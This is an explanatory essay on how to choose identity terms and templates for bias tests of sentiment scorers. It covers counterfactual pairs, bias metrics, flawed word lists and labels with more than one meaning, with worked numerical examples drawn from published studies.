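# Choosing identity terms for bias tests in sentiment analysis

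## How a sentiment bias test works

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of how positive or negative a text is. Companies run it on product reviews, survey answers and messages to customer support. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) also lists financial forecasting, hiring platforms and mental health diagnostics as uses. People act on these scores, so it matters whether a score changes with the kind of person a text mentions. To check for this, a bias test swaps the word for one group of people in a text for the word for another and compares the two scores. The result depends a great deal on which words stand for each group.

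Many sentiment systems sort texts into three classes (negative, neutral, positive), some use five grades, and others give a number on a continuous scale. VADER, a rule-based tool for social media posts, scores every text between −1 and 1, according to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025). A trained classifier usually assigns a probability to each class. If it gives a sentence 70% positive, 20% neutral and 10% negative, it outputs "positive". These probabilities can also be combined into a single score by giving the classes weights, such as 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative, then multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results. In this example, the score is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, turn the outputs of large language models into scores in this way.

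The simplest scorers count positive and negative words. Later ones learn from texts that people have labelled. Many users now skip the special training and ask a general language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, gave a model the text, asked whether the sentiment was negative, neutral or positive, and took the first of those three words in the output as the answer. If none of them appeared, they drew a label at random, which adds some noise. Results from prompting vary. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most prompted models matched or beat a classifier trained on a large hand-labelled sentiment dataset. In Turkish, models with further training on the task outperformed prompted ones, according to *Do We Still Need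 Fine Tuning?* (2026). Testers therefore have reason to check both trained classifiers and prompted models.

### Groups, terms and templates

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (natural language processing), set out a vocabulary for these tests. A *sensitive attribute* is a dimension on which society classes people, such as race, age, religion or nationality. A *protected group* is one value of a sensitive attribute, such as "old" within age. The name is a little misleading, because men, white people and Christians are also protected groups in this sense. An *identity term*, or group label, is a word or phrase that stands for a protected group in a test sentence. One group can have several identity terms, and Czarnowska and colleagues use both "woman" and "female" for the group "female".

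A *template* is a sentence with a slot for identity terms. Filling the slot with terms for two different groups gives a *counterfactual pair*, two texts meant to differ only in the group they mention. Testers can also make such pairs from real sentences. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines the operation as replacing every word tied to the original group with the corresponding word for the other group and leaving all other words unchanged. For example, turning a sentence about a man into one about a woman requires changing every "he", "his" and "husband" in it.

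### A small worked test

In this example, nationality is the sensitive attribute, and "Norwegian" and "Peruvian" are the identity terms. The five templates below come from Czarnowska and colleagues. The scores are invented, as is the scorer, which rates texts from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) and classifies anything under 0.40 as negative and anything over 0.60 as positive.

| Template | Correct class | Norwegian | Peruvian |
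|---|---|---|---|
| I liked that {X} writer. | positive | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| This summit is a wonderful event to celebrate {X} folk. | positive | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| I watched a documentary about {X} writers. | neutral | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| The main character was {X}. | neutral | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| What a sad day to be {X}. | negative | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The *score gap* is the difference in average score between texts that name different groups. The Norwegian sentences average 0.59 and the Peruvian ones 0.53, so the gap is 0.06. More than half of it comes from the documentary sentence.

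Another way to compare the groups is to count one harmful kind of mistake. The *negative-sentiment false positive rate* is the share of positive or neutral texts that the scorer wrongly calls negative. Four of the five templates are positive or neutral. The scorer calls none of these negative with "Norwegian" and one negative with "Peruvian", where the score of 0.38 falls below the cut-off, so the rates are 0% and 25%. The false positive rate gap is therefore 25 percentage points, which sounds far worse than 0.06.

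The two measures can easily disagree. Suppose the scorer rated every Peruvian sentence exactly 0.05 lower than the matching Norwegian one, but no sentence crossed a cut-off as a result. There would be a score gap, but the false positive rate gap would be zero. Which figure matters more depends on how the scores are used. A company that averages thousands of reviews will see a small, steady shift in its results, whereas one that forwards only "negative" messages to a complaints team will be affected by messages that are wrongly labelled. Czarnowska and colleagues advise using at least one measure based on the final labels and one based on the probabilities used to assign them.

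Four sentences are far too few to estimate a rate, because a single error moves it by 25 points. Czarnowska and colleagues use 60 templates per attribute, a third of them for each class. Definitions also differ. Kohankhaki and colleagues subtract the average rate over all groups instead of the rate for one other group, so in the example they would report +12.5 points for Peruvians and −12.5 for Norwegians. The false positive rate counts only texts wrongly called negative, so it misses other kinds of error. For example, *BIPOLAR* (2025), a test with matched statements about Russia and Ukraine, found that models such as GPT-4 and Claude tended to rate negative events targeting Ukraine, and positive ones targeting Russia, as too close to neutral.

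The tester also can't tell from either gap whether the scorer marks Peruvians down or Norwegians up. That requires a *no-attribute baseline*, the same text with no group mentioned, such as "I watched a documentary about writers." Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) applied the idea to firms in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*. They had language models score financial texts with and without the company's name, and took the difference as the bias.

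### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the historical model for these tests. The corpus is built from eleven short templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four do not, as in "I saw Amanda in the market." Each template has a slot for a person, which is filled with one of 60 names or noun phrases. Twenty are gendered noun phrases in pairs ("my sister", "my brother"), and 40 are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The emotion templates also use 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. That makes 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences with an emotion word and 4 × 60 = 240 without, or 8,640 in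 all.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad included the corpus in a 2018 contest on detecting emotion in tweets, as a second test set whose purpose the entrants learned only afterwards. Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions, which are the "two hundred systems" of the paper's title. The submissions cover five tasks. Four involve rating the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, and the fifth involves rating valence, which is how positive the writer's state of mind is. Only 36 submissions were for valence, the task closest to ordinary sentiment analysis.

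The gender comparison paired each sentence about a woman with the matching sentence about a man, averaging the scores across first names, which gave 1,584 pairs of scores per submission. Only first names signalled race, so the race comparison paired the average score for African American names with the average for European American names, which gave 144 pairs. A statistical test then showed whether a submission consistently scored one group higher.

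On valence, 29 of the 36 submissions gave lower scores to sentences with African American names, four gave them higher scores, and three showed no significant difference. On the emotion tasks, most submissions predicted more anger, fear and sadness, and less joy, for those sentences. For gender, 22 of the 36 valence submissions scored sentences about women as more positive than those about men, and nine scored them as less positive. *Bias Beyond English* (2023), a later study of sentiment bias in several languages, offers an explanation. Men are stereotyped as competent, but also as violent and aggressive, and a sentiment scorer can pick up on the negative associations.

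The average gaps were small, though. In submissions that leaned significantly one way, they were 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, although one pair differed by 0.34. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that a significance test measures how unlikely a difference would be by chance, not how large it is. A system that shifts every sentence's score slightly in the same direction will therefore show up as biased. The result of 29 out of 36 is good evidence that the 2018 systems leaned the same way, but weak evidence about how much harm they did.

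Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not say where the bias came from. Their own baseline system, which learned only from single words in the contest's training tweets and used no outside word lists or pre-trained components, predicted very slightly higher valence for African American names, the reverse of the common pattern. The tweets alone therefore do not seem to explain that pattern, and the outside resources that many teams added are an obvious possible cause.

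Many of these 2018 systems combined word lists with small neural networks, as was typical at the time. *Bias Beyond English* found pre-trained models much less biased than older baseline classifiers, with different patterns of bias. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) ran the Equity Evaluation Corpus again on four small language models, which they prompted to rate emotional intensity from 1 to 100. All four gave marginally higher ratings to sentences about women. The 2018 systems had shared a direction on race, but these models did not: Mistral-7B rated intensity higher for European American names and Phi-3.5 for African American ones, while Llama 3.1 8B rated one group higher for anger and fear and the other higher for joy and sadness. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what companies use at the end of 2026.

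Elbouanani and colleagues ran a newer and much larger test, with 1.9 billion data points from sixteen models. They swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in tasks that included sentiment analysis. The models gave better ratings to Western and wealthier countries. Bias grew with model size and shrank with instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. Although this result concerns countries rather than people, it is strong evidence that swapping a name can still change the score.

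### Testing a scorer and using one

In all the tests so far, people chose the sentences and tested the scorer. Researchers also use sentiment scorers to look for bias in the text a language model writes. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, an opening about a friend's occupation and had it write 1,000 continuations for "baker" and 1,000 for "accountant". They then scored the results with Google's sentiment service, and the baker texts came out more positive.

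It is tempting to read that as a fact about GPT-2. But the scorer may have its own reaction to the word "accountant" wherever the word appears in the text. Let *w* be the average sentiment that a fair reader would find in the writing about a group, and *r* the amount that the scorer adds or takes off because of the label. Then, roughly:

observed gap = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) + (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Suppose a language model writes equally warmly about Norwegians and Peruvians, with a true average sentiment of 0.60 for both, but the scorer subtracts 0.06 from the score of any text that contains "Peruvian". The tester will find a gap of 0.06 and wrongly attribute it to the language model. If the model instead wrote more warmly about Peruvians, with a true average of 0.66, the tester would find no gap.

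Huang and colleagues knew about this problem and used three scorers. Two were trained systems, and the third only counted positive and negative opinion words. Its word list contained no group labels, so the labels could not directly affect its scores. But it was only 69.6% accurate on a standard set of sentences, compared with 92.7% for one of the trained scorers.

Another remedy is to hide the label. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the group words with "XYZ" before human raters saw the text. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) replaced each group descriptor with the neutral-sounding "left-handed" before automatic classification. This helps, but other cues can remain, such as a "she" later in the sentence.

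Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, left the labels in. They scored the opening and the continuation together because, they said, sentiment tools often handle sentence fragments badly. When they ran two tools on the same GPT-2 texts, the ratio of female to male scores was 1.03 with one and 0.94 with the other, so the direction of the "bias" depended on the scorer. A tester who ran only one of the tools would not have seen this. However, both ratios are close to 1, and the second tool seems an odd choice because they describe it as a model fine-tuned for sentiment on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

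A bias test that scores sentiment might measure the wrong thing, even if the scores are accurate. Sheng and colleagues distinguish a text's sentiment from its *regard* for a group, meaning how the text makes the group look. For example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but makes XYZ look good. When people rated sentences for both qualities, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about how others saw a person and 0.70 for sentences about jobs.

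### The assumption behind the swap

Whatever the scorer is used for, the tests assume that swapping the identity term changes only the group, so any gap in scores must be a response to the group. If the swap also changes something else, that other change may cause some or all of the gap.

Elbouanani and colleagues address part of this problem by writing sentences whose wording determines the correct answer. If a country's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", the country was not credible, whichever country is named. Swapping the name then leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it can still change more than the group being tested.

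Swapping the identity term sometimes makes a sentence meaningless. Kardkovács and colleagues cite an item from CrowS-Pairs, a crowdsourced collection of stereotypes, that insults Asian drivers by referring to the shape of their eyes. The sentence no longer makes sense if "White" replaces "Asian", so a change in score could reflect the nonsense rather than bias. Automatic rewriting can also introduce errors. Kardkovács and colleagues told a language model to vary their test sentences without changing the social group, but one of their examples turns an "Asian engineer" into an "Eastern technician".

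Other failures come from the label itself and are harder to spot, because the sentence still reads well. An *ambiguous label* is an identity term with another meaning, such as "black", which is also a colour. A *vague label* is one with an unclear boundary, such as "old", which could start at 50 or at 80. *Overlapping categories* are groups that can share members, such as Hispanic and white, so swapping one label for the other may not change the person described.

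## Where lists of group labels come from

Before writing test sentences, a tester needs a list of groups to compare and a list of words for each group. Some testers write both lists themselves. Others take them from official categories, reference works or earlier papers, and many mix these sources.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) compiled 51 common identity terms by hand to test a system that flags rude comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Most are words such as "gay", "muslim" and "white", but the list also includes "feminist", which describes a person's views. Czarnowska and colleagues later used terms from this list to test sentiment analysis.

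Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2023), in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, combined the lists from six earlier works and added inflected forms of each word, which gave them 507 terms for gender, 167 for race and 332 for religion. Pooling the lists still left a gap, because none of the six works had any terms for non-binary people. Kadan and colleagues collected 97 such terms from articles and websites and had an expert in gender studies check them. Even a long list may not match real text. When they searched a collection of about 10,000 tweets for sentences that contained both an emotion word and one of the 97 terms, they found none.

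Meta AI built its list from terms people use to describe themselves, not only dictionary terms, and invited others to add to it. This should make the list less likely to leave out the words a group prefers. But other people may use quite different words for the group in reviews or complaints, and a sentiment scorer has to handle those too.

### What a word list can hide

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, studied where such lists come from and what is in them. They collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Researchers in this area call the words *seeds*. Some seeds stand for groups, so they are identity terms, and others stand for ideas such as "unpleasant" or "career". Antoniak and Mimno found these sources:

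| Source of the words | Papers (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Taken from the texts under study | 7 |
| Reused from earlier bias research | 7 |
| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| Chosen by hand | 5 |
| Dictionaries and other word lists | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Government population data | 2 |

The counts add up to more than 18 because some papers used several sources. The papers often did not explain their choices. Some researchers listed their seeds only in their code, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

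Many of the lists had faults that were only noticeable on reading the words. A set for "domestic work" contained "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a text links women with housework would find a link because the list already includes words for women. A set for "ugliness" included "fat" and "wrinkled", so the measure itself treated these traits as ugly. Among the lists of group labels, one set for Asian people consisted of "asian" three times, "asia" twice and "china" once, while the matching set for white people contained "caucasian", "white", "america" and "europe". Any difference a test finds between these sets may come from how people write about places.

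Lists drawn from official data can also be unsuitable for bias tests. Two of the sets were lists of 20 surnames from US census data, one for Black Americans and one for white Americans. The lists share 19 names, and differ only in that one has "Howard" and the other has "Nelson". Suppose a tester put both lists into templates and the scorer rated "Howard" 0.10 lower than "Nelson". The score gap would be only 0.005 when averaged over 20 names. The tester would report almost no racial bias, even though the test had hardly compared the two groups.

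Antoniak and Mimno also measured how much the choice of words matters. They used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Researchers can measure bias by checking, for example, whether one group's vectors are closer than another group's to the vectors for unpleasant words.

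One case study involved a hypothetical scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography books. The study compared six published sets of "female" words with the same set of unpleasant words. Some sets showed no clear difference between the two genres, while others showed a much larger one. The scholar's conclusion would therefore depend on which paper the words came from. Some of this spread is unsurprising, because one of the six sets is a list of jobs stereotyped as female, such as "nanny" and "receptionist".

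The order of the words can also matter. One common method takes pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and looks for a direction that the differences share. With the original pairs, Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant direction, which separated male words from female ones. When they shuffled the same words into new pairs, no single direction stood out. With words for rich and poor, however, one direction accounted for more of the differences after shuffling than before.

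Finally, they tested whether it is harder to separate two sets of words that have similar meanings. They generated many artificial sets from Wikipedia articles and found that the more similar two sets were, the less well a single direction tended to capture the difference between them (a correlation of −0.67). The near-identical surname lists, an extreme case, scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far apart two sets end up, compared with 0.93 for "career" and "family" words.

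A year later, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, tried to reproduce the study. The original code was not public, so they rewrote all of it and asked Antoniak about missing details. They went back to the 18 papers and confirmed the table of sources. They also found that the "female" sets gave widely varying results, that shuffling pairs could change the outcome, and that overlapping name lists were hard to tell apart. The correlation with similarity appeared again in the Wikipedia articles and also in newspaper text, but in the book reviews it was almost absent or slightly positive. They could not match the original vocabulary sizes either, counting 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia articles where Antoniak and Mimno had reported 546,828.

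The main finding, that different lists for the same group give different results, has good support. The figures apply to word embeddings trained on fairly small collections of text, and there is no reason to expect the same figures from a modern sentiment scorer. The faults in the lists also affect tests of sentiment scorers, since two lists with the same surnames can't reveal a difference in any kind of test.

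### One set of lists in full

The 2021 study by Czarnowska and colleagues is a good example because it covers seven sensitive attributes and gives its sources. For race, they took six groups from the categories used in the US National Institutes of Health's diversity programmes: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and white. These categories suit a US agency that must report on its programmes, but for a bias test they lack groups for Arab people and people of mixed race, and some of the groups can overlap.

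Czarnowska and colleagues took their disability groups from an earlier paper on language models and disability. For most other attributes, they relied on Wikipedia and Wiktionary, among other sources. This gave them some groups that many tests leave out, such as Baha'is and Taoists. They sorted countries into six groups by GDP.

Some groups had many identity terms. The group "many genders" had twelve, including "pangendered", "intersex" and "hermaphrodite". "Intersex" refers to the body rather than to gender. Many people find "hermaphrodite" offensive, so the word itself could cause a low score for this group.

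Each attribute had 60 templates. Thirty were generic, such as "The main character was {X}", and thirty were specific to the attribute, such as "{Country} is the worst holiday destination." A second gender test used typically female and typically male names. Names don't fit into the generic templates, so this test had 30 new ones, such as "{Person} sadly didn't get the job", which brought its total to 60 as well.

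Czarnowska and colleagues tested two sentiment scorers, both built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained on tweets from the same 2018 contest that Kiritchenko and Mohammad studied. One sorted texts into positive and negative, and the other also had a neutral class. For each template, they averaged the scores over all the terms for a group. They then calculated a *p-value*, the probability of seeing differences at least this consistent if the scorer treated all groups alike. A small p-value means chance is a poor explanation for the differences.

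| Attribute | Groups | p-value, two-class scorer | p-value, three-class scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 13 | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Religion | 10 | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Gender, explicit terms | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Race | 6 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Nationality | 6 | 0.016 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sexual orientation | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Age | 3 | 0.049 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gender, names | 2 | 0.87 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

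The two gender results for the two-class scorer aren't directly comparable, because the tests covered different groups. The test with names compared only female and male, and its p-value of 0.87 is no evidence of a difference. The test with explicit terms, which had a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, checked for any difference among eight groups, including trans, non-binary and cis people (those whose gender matches the one recorded at birth). Czarnowska and colleagues found the biggest problem with "cis", because the scorer handled positive sentences that named cis people differently from the rest. That alone could produce a tiny p-value even if "woman" and "man" scored exactly the same, so the two results don't show that the scorer reacts to the word "woman" but not to the name "Anna".

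The templates differed too, so they may explain part of the contrast. A fair comparison would use only female and male terms, in sentences where both "the woman" and "Anna" fit. With the three-class scorer, even the names gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so using names does not reliably remove the difference.

Ranking the attributes by p-value would also be a mistake. Disability and religion, which have the most groups, have the smallest p-values on both scorers. This is partly expected, because each extra group adds more scores and another chance that one group stands out. The test with two sets of names has 60 pairs of scores, so even if the scorer rates women lower in every sentence, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (½)⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is still larger than those for disability and religion. But the number of groups does not fully explain the results. Race has six groups but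 the largest p-value on the three-class scorer, and disability also had the worst results on measures of how large the differences were.

### How the number of groups changes the result

Measures of size can depend on the number of groups too. Dixon and colleagues introduced a popular one. It takes the false positive rate for each identity term, finds how far it is from the overall rate, and adds up these distances:

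|FPR − FPR₁| + |FPR − FPR₂| + … + |FPR − FPRₙ|

If every group is 0.02 away from the overall rate, the total is 0.06 for the three age groups in the table and 0.26 for the 13 disability groups. The scorer then looks more than four times as biased on disability, although it is equally far off for every group. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that many later papers relied on this measure alone, and they recommend dividing the total by the number of groups.

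Another measure in their survey increases with the number of groups, even if the average difference between them stays the same. It adds up the differences between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups, not the number of pairs. Three groups form three pairs, while 13 groups form 78, so an average difference of 0.02 per pair gives a result of 0.02 for three groups and 0.12 for 13.

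Even correct averaging can hide one badly treated group. Suppose a scorer has the same false positive rate for 12 groups and a rate 13 percentage points (0.13) higher for the thirteenth. Each of the 12 groups is then 0.01 below the overall rate and the thirteenth is 0.12 above it, so the average distance is about 0.018. That is slightly less than the 0.02 in the earlier example, where every group was a little off. The two scorers have similar averages but need very different repairs. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore advise testers to report the results for each group, though for lack of space they did so themselves only for gender in their sentiment tests.

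Many testers report the distance between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups. This distance grows with the number of groups even when the scorer has no bias, because random variation always puts some group at the top and another at the bottom. Statisticians use *d*₂ for the expected distance between the highest and lowest of *n* independent, normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1. SAS's *D2 Function* gives the formula, and Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* lists values of 1.13 for two groups, 1.69 for three, 3.08 for ten and 3.34 for 13.

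If each group's average score varies by about 0.01 depending on which templates the tester wrote, chance alone will produce a gap of about 0.011 between two groups and about 0.033 between the highest and lowest of 13 groups. Likewise, a tester who tries ten identity terms and reports the gap between the best and the worst should expect almost three times as much noise as with two terms. These figures are rough because real scores are not perfectly independent or normal.

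Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects all the common ways of summing up differences between groups. For the variance, which measures how widely the groups' results spread around their average, they worked out the exact error:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The standard error is the uncertainty in one group's result. It always adds to the observed variance, which is therefore too high on average. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the standard errors and subtracting them. Lum and colleagues ran a simulation 1,000 times in which 100 groups had the same true accuracy, so the true variance was zero. The usual 95% uncertainty interval never included zero, but with their full correction it did more than 99% of the time. On real census data, the uncorrected method showed a clear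 difference between racial groups in how often a model recognised high earners. After the correction, they could no longer rule out that there was no difference.

In their simulations, the error grew with the number of groups because they divided the same 5,000 people into smaller and smaller groups. In a template test, however, every group gets the same sentences, so the formula implies that adding groups doesn't change the error in the variance as long as the standard errors stay the same. This makes the corrected variance a better choice than the gap between the highest and lowest group scores for comparing age, which has three groups, with disability, which has 13.

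Testers can pool groups to reduce their number, as Czarnowska and colleagues did with countries. This reduces noise but can hide a problem that affects only one group. Splitting about 195 countries into six pools puts roughly 32 in each. If the scorer rates sentences about one country 0.16 lower than the rest, the average for its pool falls by only 0.005. Nationality was the least affected attribute in the study, perhaps partly because of the pooling.

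The result also depends on what the countries in each pool have in common. Pools based on GDP can show whether a model treats rich and poor countries differently. In a separate test of how well a model recognises place names, Czarnowska and colleagues found a large gap between the richest countries and poorer ones. But grouping by GDP puts China and Japan in the same pool as the United States, so the preference for Western countries that Elbouanani and colleagues found in newer models could partly cancel out. The choice of GDP measure also matters, because India ranks near the top by total GDP but in the lower half by GDP per person.

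### How recent benchmarks justify their lists

Antoniak and Mimno asked researchers to trace where their words come from, compare them with alternatives, and publish the full list with reasons. Some recent work does part of this. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports pilot tests with near-synonyms such as "heterosexual" and "straight". The results were similar, so the researchers chose the more popular terms. They kept the terms used in earlier psychological studies for the groups those studies had covered, so that they could compare results. A pilot like this takes little work and gives readers a reason to trust the choice, at least for the models in the pilot.

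Another approach is to ask people who know the groups. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), a study of bias in Indian contexts, defined 27 groups along six lines, including region, spoken language and caste, which a list copied from a US agency would have lacked. A panel of 20 schoolteachers, university staff and native speakers reviewed the groups and the stereotypes attached to them. After their feedback, the researchers removed or reworded stereotypes that confused caste with ethnicity or seemed too old-fashioned.

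However, researchers still often reuse existing lists. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of methods for measuring bias, relies mainly on five existing benchmarks, including StereoSet from 2021. Shared benchmarks let researchers compare results across papers and years, but any fault in the original lists spreads to every paper that uses them.

Some benchmarks do not list the groups they cover. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) analyses results by group, but three of its datasets were published without that information, so it used GPT-4o, a language model, to read the questions and name the groups. One of the examples given to GPT-4o turns "Margaret" into "female", and another turns people with "no formal education" into "uneducated people". The groups in the analysis are therefore partly a model's interpretation of what the datasets' creators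 meant.

Language models can also search for groups that a list has missed. *The "10th Juror"* (2026) describes a system that checks administrative texts for bias. It uses nine fixed categories, such as disability, migration and religion, and a language model that searches each sentence for groups outside them. The model's instructions also cover indirect expressions, such as "newcomer", "non-Western" or, in texts about youth policy, "parents", which few lists of group labels would include. A tester could use the same method on real customer messages to find words to add to a list, but would still have to check by hand, because the model may overlook the same groups that people do.

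## Labels that also name colours or languages

"Black" can describe a person or a dress, and "Japanese" can mean a nationality or a language. When such a word appears in a test sentence, a sentiment scorer may respond to the group, the other meaning, or both. The tester sees only one score, so they can easily mistake a response to a colour for a response to people, or miss a response to people because the response to the colour cancels it out.

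### How two meanings mix

A simple formula describes the problem:

measured effect = *q* × (effect of the group meaning) + (1 − *q*) × (effect of the other meaning)

An effect here is the change in score from the no-attribute baseline. The weight *q* ranges from 0, where the scorer treats the word only as the name of a colour or language, to 1, where it treats the word only as the name of a group.

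A scorer might subtract 0.10 from a text's score when it treats "black" as a race and add 0.04 when it treats "black" as a colour, perhaps because it was trained on reviews of smart clothes. If *q*, the share of texts in which it treats the word as a race, is 0.9, the measured effect is −0.086, close to the true −0.10. If *q* is 0.5, the effect shrinks to −0.03. If *q* is 0.2, it becomes +0.012, and the tester wrongly reports that the scorer slightly favours Black people.

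Even when a label's other meaning has no effect on the score, ambiguity shrinks the label's measured effect, and it does so more for some groups than for others. Suppose the scorer deducts 0.10 for mentions of either Black or Asian people, and colours don't affect the score. "Asian" nearly always names a group, so its measured effect stays near −0.10. If "black" means the colour in half of its uses (*q* = 0.5), its measured effect is only −0.05. The tester then finds a gap of 0.05 between two groups that the scorer treats identically.

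A tester who knows *q* and the effect of the colour could solve the formula for the effect of the group, but a small error in *q* can make the answer very inaccurate. With the measured +0.012 above, the correct *q* of 0.2 gives the true −0.10, but a guess of 0.3 gives −0.053, about half the real effect. It is much safer to write sentences in which *q* is close to 1.

The words around the label have the most obvious influence on *q*. "Black" almost certainly refers to race in "Black people" and certainly to colour in "the black dress", but it could mean either in a bare list such as "black, white, rifle, wallet". The kind of text used to train the scorer matters too, since "black" is mostly a colour in clothing reviews. Experiments on Llama 3 suggest that training and settings can also change *q* for the same sentence.

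Languages are harder to separate from groups than colours are, because a label can refer to a language even when it describes a person. A "French teacher" may be a teacher from France or anyone who teaches French, and a "Spanish writer" may be anyone who writes in Spanish. Nationality words also describe goods. In "a cheap Chinese phone", the word gives the place of manufacture, and a scorer trained on many complaints about cheap imports may score it negatively for that reason. The formula can cover this third meaning with a third term, as long as the weights still add up to 1.

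The formula is a simplification because a scorer doesn't use only one meaning of a word, and the effects of two meanings may not simply add up. It is still useful for working out which errors are possible and how large they could be.

### A test set that separates the meanings

Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, measured the two meanings separately. They built a set of template sentences in which every ambiguous word carries a note of its meaning, taken from WordNet, a dictionary database that gives each sense of a word its own code. Three kinds of ambiguity are covered:

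- race and colour, with one word, "black", and 733 test cases
- nationality and language, with 16 words such as "Japanese", "Arabic" and "Polish", and 2,304 test cases
- a job and the related action, with six words such as "nurse" and "engineer", and 324 test cases, which compare "he" with "she"

Each test case pairs a sentence that Zhou and colleagues class as stereotypical with one they class as the opposite. For race, "Black people are arrogant" is paired with a sentence such as "Black people are friendly". For colour, "The black dress is ugly" is paired with "The black dress is elegant". For languages, Japanese is difficult to understand in the unfavourable sentence and easy to understand in the favourable one. Zhou and colleagues always put "people" or "language" after a nationality word because they expected models to struggle with sentences like "Japanese is difficult" and "Japanese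 are nice".

They ran the pairs through BERT, a language model from 2018, and SenseBERT, a version with extra training in predicting broad categories of word meaning. These models estimate how probable each word in a sentence is. For a sentence *S* of *n* words or word pieces, the test takes the average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

PLL(*S*) = (1/*n*) × [log P(*w*₁ | *S*) + … + log P(*w*ₙ | *S*)]

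The model has access to the whole sentence while it does this. A higher value means the sentence fits better with what the model has learned. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence gets the higher value, minus 50. It runs from −50 to 50, and a model with no overall preference scores 0. A score of 10 means the stereotypical sentence got the higher value in 60% of pairs.

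Each equal-mix row below is the simple average of the two published scores, which is what a tester would get by pooling equal numbers of sentences with each meaning.

| Meaning in the sentence | BERT-base | BERT-large | SenseBERT-base | SenseBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" as race | 10.19 | −17.59 | 14.81 | 0.00 |
| "black" as colour | −6.64 | −8.88 | −2.96 | 9.84 |
| *Equal mix* | *1.8* | *−13.2* | *5.9* | *4.9* |
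| Nationality | 5.79 | 4.28 | 15.34 | 8.10 |
| Language | −0.17 | 6.25 | −2.95 | −3.82 |
| *Equal mix* | *2.8* | *5.3* | *6.2* | *2.1* |

BERT-base preferred the unfavourable sentence in about 60% of pairs about Black people and about 43% of pairs about black objects. An equal mix of the two would score about 1.8 percentage points above 50%, which looks like almost no bias. The two meanings would cancel out if the share of pairs about people, *q*, were about 0.39.

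Mixing race and colour sentences can also produce a false finding of racial bias. SenseBERT-large had no preference in the race sentences but leaned towards the unfavourable sentences about black objects. An equal mix gives a score of 4.9, which a tester who didn't know about the colour sentences would wrongly report as racial bias.

For nationality labels, an equal mix of the two meanings would more than halve the score in three of the four models. The exception is BERT-large, which scored higher on language than on nationality. The effect of the other meaning varies from model to model, so no standard correction can work for all of them.

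The figures for "black" deserve some caution. The published percentages match a split of the 733 test pairs into 108 for race and 625 for colour. If the 108 race pairs were independent, chance alone would move the score by up to about 9 points either way in 95% of cases, so BERT-base's 10.19 is only just outside that range. The pairs are not really independent, since they reuse five pleasant words, five unpleasant words and four templates. This may partly explain why the race score changes from 10.19 in BERT-base to −17.59 in BERT-large.

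The test also has no comparison group for race, because "black" was the only colour word and there are no sentences about white people. If BERT generally assigns a higher probability to "arrogant" than to "friendly" after "people are", the score will be positive for reasons unrelated to race. The example sentences use different adjectives for people ("friendly", "arrogant") and dresses ("elegant", "ugly"), which may account for some of the difference between the two meanings.

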